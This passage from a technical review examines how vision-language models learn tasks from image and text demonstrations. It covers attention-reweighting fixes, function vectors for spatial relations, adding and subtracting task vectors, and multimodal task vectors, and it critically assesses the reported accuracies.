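If the rule fails to reach the query, helping it along should improve accuracy. Wang and Li tried this with a method called Mapping-Guided Inference, which changes the attention weights while the model runs and requires no training. It begins by finding the layer where the example answers focus most narrowly on their images. The measure of focus is entropy,

H(p) = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

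where p_j is the share of attention that goes to image token j. Low entropy means that a few tokens receive most of the attention. The method adds up the entropy over all examples and attention heads and picks the layer with the lowest total.

In that layer, it marks the image tokens that receive more than 1.5 times the average attention from the example's answer. In later layers, it multiplies the query's attention to the marked tokens by λ and rescales the weights so they sum to one again. Wang and Li set λ to 2 for synthetic tasks and 6 for questions about photographs.

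The table gives accuracy with four image examples, before and after the change. Besides the odd-one-out task, two tasks require the model to infer an arithmetic operation, one from numbers on a clock face and the other from a written sum with a missing operator. The questions in OK-VQA are about photographs and require outside knowledge.

| Model | Odd one out | Clock | Missing operator | OK-VQA |
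|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.09 → 70.17 | 63.45 → 64.49 | 77.59 → 77.93 | 48.13 → 48.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.45 → 78.45 | 74.14 → 74.48 | 97.93 → 98.28 | 52.67 → 53.13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 72.93 → 73.85 | 66.90 → 66.90 | 47.93 → 48.28 | 48.39 → 49.51 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.62 → 79.54 | 76.55 → 76.90 | 70.00 → 70.34 | 48.37 → 49.29 |

No score fell, but no gain was larger than 1.1 points. Each of the three synthetic tests has 290 queries, so one more correct answer adds 0.34 points. The gains on these tests come from at most about three more correct answers, and most come from only one.

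Wang and Li's search for good settings also suggests that the effect is very small. On the odd-one-out task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 68.28 percent with λ = 1, which leaves attention unchanged, and 68.97 percent with λ = 2 when the change began at layer 14, a difference of two answers. The score was 68.28 percent again when the change began at layer 16, which the researchers list as their setting for this model.

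The method also more than doubled the total time per query. Generating an answer took 842 milliseconds instead of 800, and finding the right layer took another 876.

The repair is weak evidence for Wang and Li's claim that transfer is the bottleneck, because it raised the score by only one point in a model where the gap reached 25 points. Either poor transfer accounts for only a small part of the gap, or drawing more attention to the right parts of the example images does not fix poor transfer.

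### How much attention goes to images

Wang and Li also compared how much attention the query's last token gives to each text token and each image token in the examples. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text tokens received far more attention at every layer. Gemma-3-12B alternated between layers that attended more to text and layers that attended more to images.

dos Santos and colleagues found a strong preference for text in most of the older models they examined. Their captioning test, described earlier, covered seven VLMs with four to nine billion parameters and three sets of photographs: MS COCO, Flickr30K and NoCaps. The score, CIDEr-D, measures how closely a caption resembles captions written by people.

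Blacking out the demonstration photographs made little difference to most of the models, but removing them had more varied effects. The two LLaVA models and one version of InstructBLIP did better with captions alone, which suggests that the extra images had interfered with the task. The base version of Idefics2 and the other InstructBLIP model did much worse, especially with few demonstrations. Dos Santos and colleagues think that the base version of Idefics2 did worse because captions without images no longer resembled its training data. This would explain why blacking out the images did less harm, since blacked-out images preserve the format even though they convey nothing about the scene.

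The researchers then examined attention in five of the models, using prompts with five demonstrations. Their conclusion that the models rely mainly on text fits some of the five better than others. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave gave almost no attention to the demonstration images and concentrated on the captions in its early and middle layers. The base version of Idefics2 attended to the last few images in early layers and to the captions afterwards. LLaVA-v1.5 gave the captions little attention. InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B, the only one of the five whose language model stayed frozen throughout training, concentrated on the images.

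In Idefics2 and LLaVA, the largest share of attention went to the opening words of the prompt, such as "User:". These words are the same in every prompt and can't convey anything about the demonstrations, so the total attention to text overstates how much the model learns from the text.

Instruction tuning seemed to weaken learning from demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the tuned version of Idefics2 did much better than the base version, but with many demonstrations it scored about 20 CIDEr-D points lower. The tuned version also appeared to use little of the middle of the prompt after the first layer.

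However, captioning may be a poor test of whether models can learn from images. All seven models could already describe a photograph, so the demonstrations mostly had to show the expected style, and captions alone can do that. A model might attend more to the images if it needed them to identify the task.

### Demonstrations that correct a false expectation

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026) shows that larger models from 2025 and 2026 do use demonstration images when the answer depends on them. A training prior is an expectation a model learned from its training data. Because of such a prior, a model may answer that a peacock has two legs even when the picture has been edited to show three.

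The study covers five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces and describing where one object is relative to another. Of the 1,160 pictures in the main test, 650 match expectations and 510 contradict them. With 16 demonstrations, the largest Qwen3-VL model improved by 27.2 points on the pictures that contradict expectations and by 2.9 on the others. If the demonstrations had taught only the answer format, the model should have improved by similar amounts on both groups.

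The design also addresses shortcuts reported in earlier studies. A model can appear to learn a task by copying an answer from a similar or recent demonstration, or by giving the most common answer, known as majority voting. If most animals in a prompt had four legs, a model could score well by voting even if it ignored the pictures. The researchers therefore gave each possible answer a nearly equal number of demonstrations. This removes most of the benefit of voting, though it does not prevent a model from copying the answer of the most similar picture.

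They also varied the demonstrations for leg counting in Qwen3-VL-32B. All the prompts with demonstrations had 16 of them.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Animals with leg counts | 54.4% |
| Flat shapes with counts | 43.5% |
| Animals with colours | 34.6% |
| Traffic signs with shapes | 25.2% |
| Blank images with leg counts | 28.4% |

Demonstrations of counting flat shapes helped the model count legs, while demonstrations of other tasks helped little or hurt performance. So the model seems to learn something about counting that carries over to different pictures. Replacing the demonstration images with blank ones lowered the score below what the model got without demonstrations, whereas black images had made little difference to captioning. A caption still provides useful words when its image is missing, but the number "3" beside a blank image gives the model no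 information about how to count and may mislead it.

In these tests, the prompt states the question, so the model does not have to infer the task. In another part of the study, the model must infer part of the task from the demonstrations, which is closer to the conditions in which task vectors form. For example, the question asks about an unspecified "target shape", and only the demonstrations show that the target is always the circle. The table gives the percent accuracy with no demonstrations and with 16.

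| Task | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 43.8 → 71.9 | 23.8 → 72.4 |
| Colour | 52.5 → 84.5 | 54.2 → 81.2 |
| Shape | 61.7 → 64.2 | 67.9 → 81.1 |
| Direction | 22.5 → 71.4 | 15.8 → 92.0 |
| Spatial relation | 25.0 → 38.0 | 33.3 → 45.6 |

Large models can therefore infer an unstated rule from images. Their success varied with the demonstrations, with standard deviations of 13 to 28 points across sets. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller and older model, got worse on four of the five tasks. The study has no matching text version, so it does not show whether text would have taught the large models more.

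### Shared vectors and missing alignment

Luo and colleagues tested whether a model can use a state from one kind of example to perform a task on another kind of query, and they conclude that text and image examples lead to a shared task representation. Wang and Li measured how well a model learns from each kind of example in an ordinary prompt, and where its attention goes. They conclude that models lack "reasoning-level alignment" between visual and textual representations. Because the two studies measured different things, their conclusions don't necessarily conflict.

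Both conclusions can hold for the same model. Image examples might produce the same kind of state as text examples, but a weaker or less reliable one. The states would then group by task and work across modalities, but prompts with image examples would still give worse results. The patching results for Idefics2 fit this explanation. Image examples lowered accuracy for both text and image queries, but a mismatch in modality between the examples and the query had almost no additional effect.

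The studies also examine different stages of the process. Luo and colleagues extract the vector at the final colon, after information from the examples has arrived there. Their experiment therefore cannot show why an image vector is weak. The model may have processed the examples incorrectly, or it may have processed them correctly but passed too little information to the colon. Wang and Li try to separate these causes and attribute weak vectors to the second, but their evidence is mainly attention weights and a fix that had little effect.

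Cross-modal patching on the odd-one-out task would connect the two lines of work. Researchers could take a vector from the sentence examples and insert it while Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers a query about a picture. If accuracy approached the 88.4 percent that the model reaches on sentences, the model could evidently apply the rule to pictures, so the errors would have to arise when it learns the rule from picture examples or passes it to the query. If accuracy stayed near 63.6 percent, the model would more likely be having difficulty with the query picture.

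Two findings about the middle layers are harder to reconcile. In Idefics2, the final colon already decodes to the task in these layers, even with image examples, but in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3, the last token hardly attends to the examples at that depth. Differences between the models and tasks may be enough to explain this. Alternatively, a few attention heads may carry the task to the last token even though the average attention over all heads is close to zero. When Wang and Li looked at individual heads in a randomly chosen prompt, only a few attended noticeably to the examples. Similarly, ten of GPT-J's 448 heads were enough to build a function vector.

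## Selecting attention heads for visual relations and adding vectors together

Cross-modal patching copies the whole hidden state at the final colon, so it cannot show which attention heads put the task there. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Spatial Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) searched for these heads in VLMs, using tasks that require the model to infer a relation such as "above" or "left of". They built function vectors for these relations, as Todd and colleagues had done for text tasks. They also combined the vectors to produce relations for which they had not extracted a vector.

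The original study covered only OpenFlamingo-4B, a model from 2023. An expanded version from 2026 added Qwen3-VL-4B and many more photographs, and the results below come from that version.

### A relation the prompt does not name

Each picture in the main experiment shows six objects. One is the reference object, four others lie directly above, below, left and right of it, and the sixth lies well away from the rest. A demonstration consists of a picture, the name of the reference object and the name of the object in the chosen relation to it. For "above", the text might be "Q: mug. A: lamp." The query follows four such demonstrations, none of which contains the word "above".

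Fu and colleagues generated 7,000 pictures from 32 objects and kept ten other objects for a separate test. They first checked that both models could name all 42 objects, so that they would not mistake a failure to recognize an object for a failure to identify a relation. They also used photographs from GQA, a dataset that lists the objects in each picture and the relations between them. Of these, 4,226 covered seven spatial relations, and 1,413 covered five other relations, such as carrying, riding and wearing.

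### Testing one head at a time

Causal mediation analysis again starts from ā^t_{ℓj}, the mean over prompts for relation t of the last-token output a_{ℓj} of head j in layer ℓ. The researchers then write prompts with an uninformative context. These look like the normal prompts, but their four demonstrations show four different relations, so they do not favour "above" over "below". The model runs on such a prompt p̃ twice, once unchanged and once with the average ā^t_{ℓj} in place of that head's own output. The causal indirect effect (CIE) is the change in the probability of the correct answer y_q:

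CIE_{ℓj}(p̃) = P(y_q | p̃, a_{ℓj} := ā^t_{ℓj}) − P(y_q | p̃)

The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of this over the set P̃_t of uninformative prompts:

AIE_{ℓj} = (1/|P̃_t|) Σ_{p̃ ∈ P̃_t} CIE_{ℓj}(p̃)

As before, the function vector v_t is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

The following table works through the calculation for three heads and two prompts. The probabilities of the correct answer are invented.

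| Replacement | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
| Head A | 0.32 | 0.18 | +0.100 |
| Head B | 0.21 | 0.10 | +0.005 |
| Head C | 0.17 | 0.12 | −0.005 |

Head A raises the probability by 0.12 on the first prompt and 0.08 on the second, so it would go into the function vector, but the other two heads would not.

In both real models, only a small group of heads in the middle layers scored consistently high. Fu and colleagues kept 10 heads for each relation. Accuracy rose quickly as they added heads, peaked at 6 to 12, and then fell as less relevant heads added noise. Vectors from prompts with two or four demonstrations worked about equally well, and those from prompts with eight were sometimes slightly worse.

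A head may score high because it encodes a relation such as "above", or because it makes the model more likely to name any object in the picture, including the correct one. Comparing the probability of the correct object with that of the object on the opposite side would help separate these effects. Testing heads one at a time can also miss heads that matter only in combination, which is why Hojel and colleagues selected positions jointly with REINFORCE.

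### Accuracy before and after training the vector

To test a vector v_t, Fu and colleagues gave the model only a picture and the name of the reference object, and added v_t to the hidden state at the last token. The prompt did not specify which relation to use. Adding the vector raised accuracy on both the generated pictures and the photographs.

They then trained the vector v_t by gradient descent to make the correct answers more probable, keeping the model's weights fixed. The training data were 1,000 generated pictures or 2,113 photographs of spatial relations. The table gives the percent accuracy on generated pictures of the ten objects left out of training.

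| Model | Four demonstrations | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-4B | 9.4 | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 21.3 | 23.3 | 72.2 |

Naming one of the five other objects at random would score 20 percent. OpenFlamingo scored below that even with the trained vector, and Qwen3-VL scored barely above it with either demonstrations or the extracted vector. On this test, the extracted vectors are therefore weak evidence that either model encodes the relation. Qwen3-VL's low score with demonstrations also suggests that it had not worked out the relation in many of the prompts used to compute its averages.

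The trained vector's accuracy of 72.2 percent is far above chance, so Qwen3-VL can evidently use the positions of objects to choose an answer, but four demonstrations rarely make it do so. The trained vector may not resemble what the model forms from demonstrations, because training can produce any vector that leads to correct answers.

The layout of the pictures also allows a shortcut. The reference object is always near the centre, so naming the object at the top of the picture will usually give the same answer as naming the object above the mug. Testing the vector on pictures with the reference object near an edge would show which rule it conveys. The photographs have less regular layouts, and on them the trained vectors still more than doubled the accuracy of prompting without demonstrations and beat prompting with four demonstrations in both models.

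### Locating an object and judging a relation

A model could judge that a mug is left of a plate by working out where each object is and comparing the positions. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether VLMs depend on precise locations in this way. They ran LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 614 photographs, using one kind of prompt to ask for the coordinates of a box around an object and another to ask how two objects were related.

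Their version of causal mediation analysis changes the picture rather than the demonstrations. The researchers erased an object from a photograph and filled the gap with plausible background. They ran the model on the edited photograph, then restored the output of one head from the run on the original. The mediation fraction is the share of the lost performance that this head restores:

MF = (L_base − L_patched) / (L_base − L_src)

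Here L is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is lower when the model assigns that answer a higher probability. L_src is measured on the original photograph, L_base on the edited one, and L_patched on the edited one with the head restored. MF is 1 if restoring the head brings the loss all the way back to L_src, and 0 if the loss stays at L_base.

The ten highest-scoring heads for localization and the ten for relations had three in common in the larger LLaVA model and two in each of the other models. The top 50 for each task had seven in common in the smaller LLaVA model and three in each of the others. The language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 heads, so two random selections of 50 would share about three. Apart from a couple of shared heads, then, the overlap in that model is no larger than chance. Some of the difference between the two tasks' rankings could be noise,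 because most heads score near zero and the rankings are based on at most 50 pairs of photographs. Ranking the heads twice for the same task, on different photographs, would show how much overlap to expect.

Removing heads made the two tasks look less independent. Performance on each task fell most when Liu and colleagues removed that task's top heads, but accuracy on relations also fell sharply when they removed the heads for localization. They conclude that both tasks use the same early information about the objects, which largely different heads then process for each task.

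A relation also requires less precise information than a box does. When the researchers replaced the image tokens covering an object with an average image token, Qwen2.5-VL's score for locating the object fell from 84.5 to 19.6 percent, but its accuracy on relations fell only from 96.1 to 94.8 percent. Widening the replaced area by one token lowered the scores to 2.6 and 89.7 percent, so an object's surroundings seem to help indicate roughly where it is. The smaller LLaVA model adds little evidence because its accuracy on relations was already no better than guessing, at 24.8 percent with four options.

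The heads that Liu and colleagues selected probably carry different information from those that Fu and colleagues selected. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the prompt states the question and the object is removed from the picture, so a high-scoring head carries information about the object. In the function vector experiment by Fu and colleagues, the picture stays the same and the demonstrations change, so a high-scoring head should carry information about which relation to apply. A function vector for "above" therefore doesn't need to contain the position of anything. In the earlier split into two functions, the heads from the function vector experiment belong to G, which forms the task vector, and those of Liu and colleagues belong to F, which applies the task to the query.

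### Mixing four relations to get a diagonal

If "above" and "right of" are separate directions in the model's activations, a mixture of the two might mean "above and to the right". Fu and colleagues tested this on the four diagonal relations, for which they had no vectors. The model gets one worked example, a picture in which object y_1 lies diagonally from object x_1. The researchers insert each of the four basic vectors in turn and record how probable y_1 becomes. These probabilities set the weights of the mixture:

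w_t = P(y_1 | x_1, v_t) / Σ_{t'} P(y_1 | x_1, v_{t'})  and  v_composite = Σ_t w_t v_t

In another invented example, suppose y_1 lies above and to the right of x_1, and the model assigns y_1 a probability of 0.30 with the vector for "above", 0.20 with "right of", and 0.05 with each of the other two. Dividing each probability by their total, 0.60, gives weights of 0.50, 0.33, 0.08 and 0.08. The researchers then insert the mixture while the model answers a query about a new picture.

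OpenFlamingo's accuracy was 16.8 percent, compared with 8.1 percent when it was given four demonstrations of the diagonal relation. Qwen3-VL's accuracy was 45.1 percent, compared with 28.7 percent with the demonstrations. These pictures also contain five possible answers, so naming one at random would be correct 20 percent of the time. OpenFlamingo again did worse than this, while Qwen3-VL did much better.

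The similarities between the basic vectors help explain the difference. In OpenFlamingo, every pair had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Any mixture of four nearly identical vectors is nearly the same vector, so the weights can hardly have mattered. The improvement probably came from something the four have in common, such as a tendency to name another object in the picture. The same doubt applies to another test, in which OpenFlamingo's vectors extracted from generated pictures worked about as well on photographs as vectors extracted from the photographs themselves.

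In Qwen3-VL, the similarities ranged from −0.02 to 0.56, so different weights produce clearly different mixtures. However, the similarities do not match how the relations are arranged in space. "Above" and "below" had a similarity of 0.01, so they were unrelated rather than opposite, and "above" was closer to "right of" than to any other relation. Testing a mixture with four equal weights would show how much of the gain depends on choosing the right relations. Fu and colleagues mention that fixed mixtures, such as half "above" and half "right of", might do even better, but they wanted the weights to come from the example.

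### Adding vectors for two-part questions

Shi and colleagues tested another kind of combination, in which a question has two parts that both matter. They extracted one vector from demonstrations about shape and another from demonstrations about colour, added them, and inserted the sum while the model answered a question about both:

θ_compose = θ_shape + θ_colour

They compared the result with the vectors described earlier, which came directly from demonstrations of the two-part task. The tasks on generated scenes also covered material, size and position. Those on photographs, again from GQA, also covered material. The table averages the published accuracies over the two-part tasks.

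| Model and pictures | Tasks | Three demonstrations | Direct vector | Sum of two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-8B, generated | 10 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| IDEFICS-8B, photographs | 3 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, generated | 5 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, photographs | 3 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, generated | 5 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, photographs | 3 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

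In IDEFICS-8B, the sum worked about as well as the direct vector. Sums of two randomly chosen subtask vectors averaged 0.39 on the generated scenes and 0.26 on the photographs, so the choice of vectors mattered. In the other two models, addition worked on photographs and failed on generated scenes. The failure in Qwen2-VL is more informative because its direct vectors worked well on the same tasks. Shi and colleagues describe Qwen2-VL's results as moderate but stable, which fits the photographs better than the generated scenes.

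The number of demonstrations also mattered. In IDEFICS-8B, summed vectors for shape and material in generated scenes scored 0.38 when the vectors came from one demonstration, 0.68 with two and 0.71 with three. The other two models' scores changed too erratically to support firm conclusions. Qwen2-VL's sum for shape and colour in generated scenes fell from 0.50 with two demonstrations to 0.18 with three, while LLaVA's sum for the same attributes in photographs rose from 0.24 to 0.69. One more demonstration seems unlikely to have such large and opposite effects, so these results need repeating.

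Results were mixed for questions with three parts. The sum of three vectors scored 0.96 on colour, size and material, compared with 0.86 for the direct vector. It also scored higher on shape, colour and size (0.90 compared with 0.87) and on shape, material and position (0.62 compared with 0.57), but lower on shape, colour and position (0.52 compared with 0.77). Random sums scored between 0.37 and 0.58 on these tasks. The example prompts that Shi and colleagues quote, such as "red cube", take yes or no as an answer. If all the tasks have this form, guessing would score about 0.5, which would make some of the successes modest.

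The evidence from inside the models is less persuasive than the accuracies. On generated scenes, the cosine similarity between the sum and the direct vector was 0.74 to 0.83 in IDEFICS-8B, depending on the layer, but higher, at 0.85 to 0.90, in the other two models, where addition failed. Shi and colleagues also removed heads one at a time and found that seven of the ten most influential heads were the same for both vectors. This number is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap for a random sum. They also found that a word such as "brown" has nearly the same representation in a one-part prompt as in a two-part one, but the same word would probably have similar representations in similar prompts whether or not the task vectors could be added.

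### Subtracting what the tasks have in common

Hojel and colleagues tried a third kind of combination in MAE-VQGAN, in which one operation has to follow another. The input was a photograph with a blanked-out square, and the desired output was a mask of the complete object, including the part behind the square. They had task vectors for inpainting and for segmentation, and one for an identity task, which copies the input unchanged. At the positions that the search had chosen for all tasks together, they inserted

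combined = inpaint + segment − identity

The combined vectors produced better masks than the segmentation vectors alone, which left holes. The researchers judged this by eye from examples and gave no scores, so the result is only suggestive.

The subtraction is the useful part of the formula. Task vectors for the same kind of prompt contain a lot that has nothing to do with the particular task, such as the layout of the prompt and the type of output. If c is this common part and s_1 and s_2 are the parts specific to two tasks, then

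θ_1 + θ_2 = 2c + s_1 + s_2

whereas a vector for the combined task would ideally be c + s_1 + s_2. The identity task uses the same grid but changes nothing in the picture, so its vectors should be close to c, and subtracting them removes the extra copy. The mixtures for diagonal relations avoid the problem in another way: their weights add up to one, so they contain c only once.

Shi and colleagues added their vectors without subtracting anything, so their sums contain c twice. This may be one reason addition failed in LLaVA and Qwen2-VL. On generated scenes, even random sums had a similarity of about 0.8 to the direct vectors in these models, compared with 0.62 to 0.71 in IDEFICS-8B, which suggests a larger common part. This doesn't fully explain the failure, because the similarities were nearly as high for photographs, where addition worked. A simple test would be to subtract the average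 of all the subtask vectors before inserting the sum.

When the right sum performs clearly better than sums of the wrong vectors, as in IDEFICS-8B, the later layers must be able to use the parts of a task vector more or less separately. If the model stored "shape and colour" under a code unrelated to those for shape and colour, adding the two vectors would not produce it. A failed addition is harder to interpret, because the model may store the combined task under its own code, or the parts may be separate but the sum may be too long, contain too much of c or be in the wrong layer.

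Even when adding task vectors works, the sum cannot represent the order of the tasks, because it is the same in either order. Order does not matter when a question concerns both shape and colour. But "inpaint, then segment" should produce a mask, while "segment, then inpaint" should produce a photograph or something close to the original input, and the two sequences have the same sum. If a network can distinguish them, it must represent their order by something other than the sum of the two task vectors.

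## Compressing hundreds of image-text examples into attention heads

The function vectors for spatial relations came from prompts with at most eight demonstrations. But researchers can average activations over many prompts, so a task vector can draw on far more demonstrations than a model can process at once. In *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024) used this averaging to give VLMs information from 400 image-text demonstrations without including any in the final prompt. Their method, multimodal task vectors (MTV), inserts average outputs into selected attention heads.

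### How many images fit in a prompt

A model's context length is the number of tokens it can process in one prompt. All four models in the main experiments have a context length of 8,192 tokens, but they use different numbers of tokens for an image.

| Model | Tokens per image | Images that fit | Tokens for 400 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 256 | 32 | 102,400 |
| VILA-1.5-8B | 144 | 56 | 57,600 |
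| Idefics2-8B | 64 | 128 | 25,600 |
| Mantis-LLaMA3-8B | 64 | 128 | 25,600 |

400 demonstrations would fill Qwen-VL's context more than 12 times over. The context can hold 32 images only if there is no text, and one of those images has to be the query. In prompts from VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, images account for 93.4 percent of the tokens, according to conference slides by Huang and colleagues. If that share applies to Qwen-VL, each demonstration takes about 274 tokens, and about 28 fit alongside the query. Memory can run out even sooner, as Qwen-VL could handle at most 25 demonstrations on a graphics processor with 48 gigabytes.

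Newer models have much longer contexts. Qwen3-VL accepts about 256,000 tokens, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). An image of 896 by 896 pixels takes 896 × 896 / (16 × 16 × 4) = 784 tokens in this model, by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), so about 330 images of that size would fit. An image half as wide and half as high takes 196 tokens, so 400 of them take 78,400. The context limit is therefore a weaker reason to use MTV than it was in 2024, but a long prompt still takes time and memory to process.

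A model also doesn't necessarily learn from everything that fits in its context. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) gave models up to almost 2,000 demonstrations with images. The closed models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro improved substantially, but open models such as Llama 3.2-Vision did not benefit. In *MMLongBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models on long prompts with images, including some with hundreds of labelled pictures. They concluded that long prompts with images were still difficult for both open and closed models.

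### Averaging over 100 prompts

In the first step of MTV, the model processes 100 separate prompts. Each contains four randomly chosen demonstrations and a query without its answer. For every attention head l, the researchers record the output z_l at the last token and average it over the prompts:

μ_l = (1/T) Σ_t z_l(I_t),  where  I_t = [(x_1 : y_1), …, (x_N : y_N), Q_t]

Here I_t is one of the T prompts, each x is an image with a question, each y is the answer, and Q_t is the query. With N = 4 and T = 100, the average uses 400 demonstrations, although the model processes at most five images at a time.

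The result differs from what the model would compute with all 400 demonstrations in one prompt, where later demonstrations could build on any of the earlier ones. In MTV, a demonstration can interact only with the others in its own small prompt. Each prompt contributes one percent of the average, so an exception that appears in only one demonstration would almost disappear.

The averages take up little space. In a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, each head outputs 128 numbers, so the averages for all 1,024 heads come to 131,072 numbers. The input vectors for 32 tokens contain the same number, whereas Qwen-VL uses 256 tokens for a single image.

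### Choosing which heads to overwrite

Replacing the output of every head would also erase the information the heads had extracted from the new query. The second step therefore selects which heads to replace, using a version of the REINFORCE search that Hojel and colleagues used in MAE-VQGAN. For each of 100 further examples with known answers, the researchers draw 32 combinations of heads, replace those heads' outputs with the averages, and measure the probability the model assigns to the first token of the correct answer. This takes 3,200 patched runs, far fewer than the search in MAE-VQGAN needed.

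In the third step, the researchers give the model a new query and overwrite the outputs of the selected heads with the averages, while the other heads run normally. Todd and colleagues had instead summed the average outputs of their selected heads and inserted the sum at one layer.

The search draws its final set of heads at random from the probabilities it arrives at, so the set can change from one search to the next. Ma, Gou and colleagues (2025), in *Where and What Matters*, found that repeated searches chose inconsistent sets of heads, and that some of the chosen heads had little or no effect on the model's answers. Accuracy seems more stable. When Huang and colleagues ran MTV with five random seeds on Qwen-VL, its accuracy on VizWiz had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Many different sets of heads may therefore work about equally well. If so, the heads chosen in any one search don't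 reliably show where the model represents the task.

### Separate examples for values and locations

Huang and colleagues use one set of examples to compute the average values they insert and another to decide where to insert them, because the final task may have a different format from the prompts used for the averages. For VizWiz, the averages come from prompts with four demonstrations, but the final query has none. A head that helps when four demonstrations are present may be useless or harmful without them. The search for where to insert the values therefore uses examples in the format of the final task, which is a single question for VizWiz and a query with two labelled pictures for the classification tasks below.

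This also means the two steps can use different amounts of data. Of the 500 examples, 400 are demonstrations that provide the averages, and the other 100 serve only to test combinations of heads.

### Answering questions about photographs

The main tests used VizWiz and OK-VQA. Some VizWiz photographs do not show enough to answer the question, in which case the correct response is "unanswerable". OK-VQA questions require knowledge from outside the picture. The table gives accuracy in percent, with MTV applied to queries without demonstrations.

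| Model and dataset | No demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations | MTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, VizWiz | 35.2 | 42.0 | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| Idefics2, VizWiz | 31.3 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 52.5 |
| VILA-1.5, VizWiz | 28.0 | 39.3 | 44.2 | 55.2 |
| Mantis-LLaMA3, VizWiz | 36.3 | 26.4 | 27.5 | 51.0 |
| Qwen-VL, OK-VQA | 58.6 | 62.0 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Idefics2, OK-VQA | 52.4 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
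| VILA-1.5, OK-VQA | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 40.6 |
| Mantis-LLaMA3, OK-VQA | 51.7 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 52.8 |

On VizWiz, MTV beat eight-shot prompting in all four models, by 1.3 points in Qwen-VL and by 8.7 to 23.5 points in the others. In Mantis-LLaMA3, demonstrations lowered accuracy when placed in the prompt but raised it when inserted into the model as activations, which resembles the cross-modal results of Luo and colleagues.

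The gains on OK-VQA were much smaller. MTV only matched four-demonstration prompting in Qwen-VL, and in Idefics2 and Mantis-LLaMA3 it was less than a point ahead of the best alternative. The test has about 5,000 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points. Only VILA-1.5 improved clearly, and its accuracy without demonstrations was about 20 points below that of the other models.

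The contents of the datasets may explain the difference. Demonstrations can show a model when to answer "unanswerable" and how short its answers should be. Both apply to every VizWiz query, but demonstrations cannot supply the particular fact that an OK-VQA question requires. If so, much of the gain on VizWiz should come from unanswerable questions. Scoring these separately from answerable ones would test this explanation.

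Ma and colleagues report that Qwen-VL scores 54.6 on OK-VQA with four demonstrations, lower than the original score, and 60.5 with MTV, so MTV leads by about six points instead of tying. However, their MTV scores on VizWiz, flowers and birds match the original ones for both models that Huang and colleagues also tested, so those scores are probably not new measurements.

*Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Ngong, Reza and Near, 2026) provides a more independent check, using MTV as a baseline with 100 prompts of eight demonstrations each. Qwen-VL reached 54.6 on VizWiz, about 19 points above its score without demonstrations, but gained only 2.0 points on OK-VQA. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, MTV lowered Qwen-VL's accuracy by 4.5 points and raised VILA-1.5's by 4.3. Huang and colleagues had reported an increase from 42.4 to 51.0 on that dataset. Both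 studies therefore found a large gain on VizWiz, but the benefit on other datasets depends on the model and the details of the experiment.

### Flowers and birds the vector has not covered

Huang and colleagues also used MTV together with demonstrations in the prompt. The tasks were to identify flowers from 102 species and birds from the 200 species in the CUB dataset. Each prompt contained one labelled picture of each of two species, followed by a query picture of one of them. The model answered "A" or "B", so guessing would score 50 percent.

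The researchers made the vectors from 30 percent of the species and tested them on the other 70 percent. They used 100 examples for the averages and 100 to select heads.

| Model | Flowers, prompt only | Flowers, prompt and MTV | Birds, prompt only | Birds, prompt and MTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 55.0 | 78.1 | 56.5 | 80.0 |
| Idefics2 | 82.8 | 83.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| VILA-1.5 | 87.4 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 89.7 |
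| Mantis-LLaMA3 | 87.4 | 89.8 | 84.0 | 89.7 |

The vector cannot have stored what the test species look like, because none of them appeared in the examples used to make it. It more likely conveys how to use this kind of prompt, by comparing the query with the two labelled pictures and answering with the right letter. That would explain why Qwen-VL, which did little better than guessing without the vector, gained 23 points, while the other models, which could already do the task, gained between 1.0 and 5.7.

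Ngong and colleagues measured 76.8 percent accuracy for Qwen-VL on flowers with ordinary MTV, close to the original figure. Accuracy rose to 96.2 percent when they limited the size of the activations and added random noise to the averages, a change meant to protect private data. They attribute the gain partly to the weakness of ordinary MTV on these tasks and suggest that limiting the size of the activations removes harmful extreme values. The exact average is evidently not the best value to insert here.

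### More demonstrations, and far fewer

The main VizWiz comparison is between an average over four-shot prompts and an eight-shot prompt. Further results for Qwen-VL allow a comparison between prompts of the same length. The first two rows are averages over five random seeds.

| Demonstrations per prompt | Ordinary prompting | MTV from 100 prompts | MTV from 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.3 | 45.2 | 48.3 |
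| 8 | 42.9 | 50.4 | 51.8 |
| 20 | 49.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| 25 | 49.8 | 56.4 | 51.4 |

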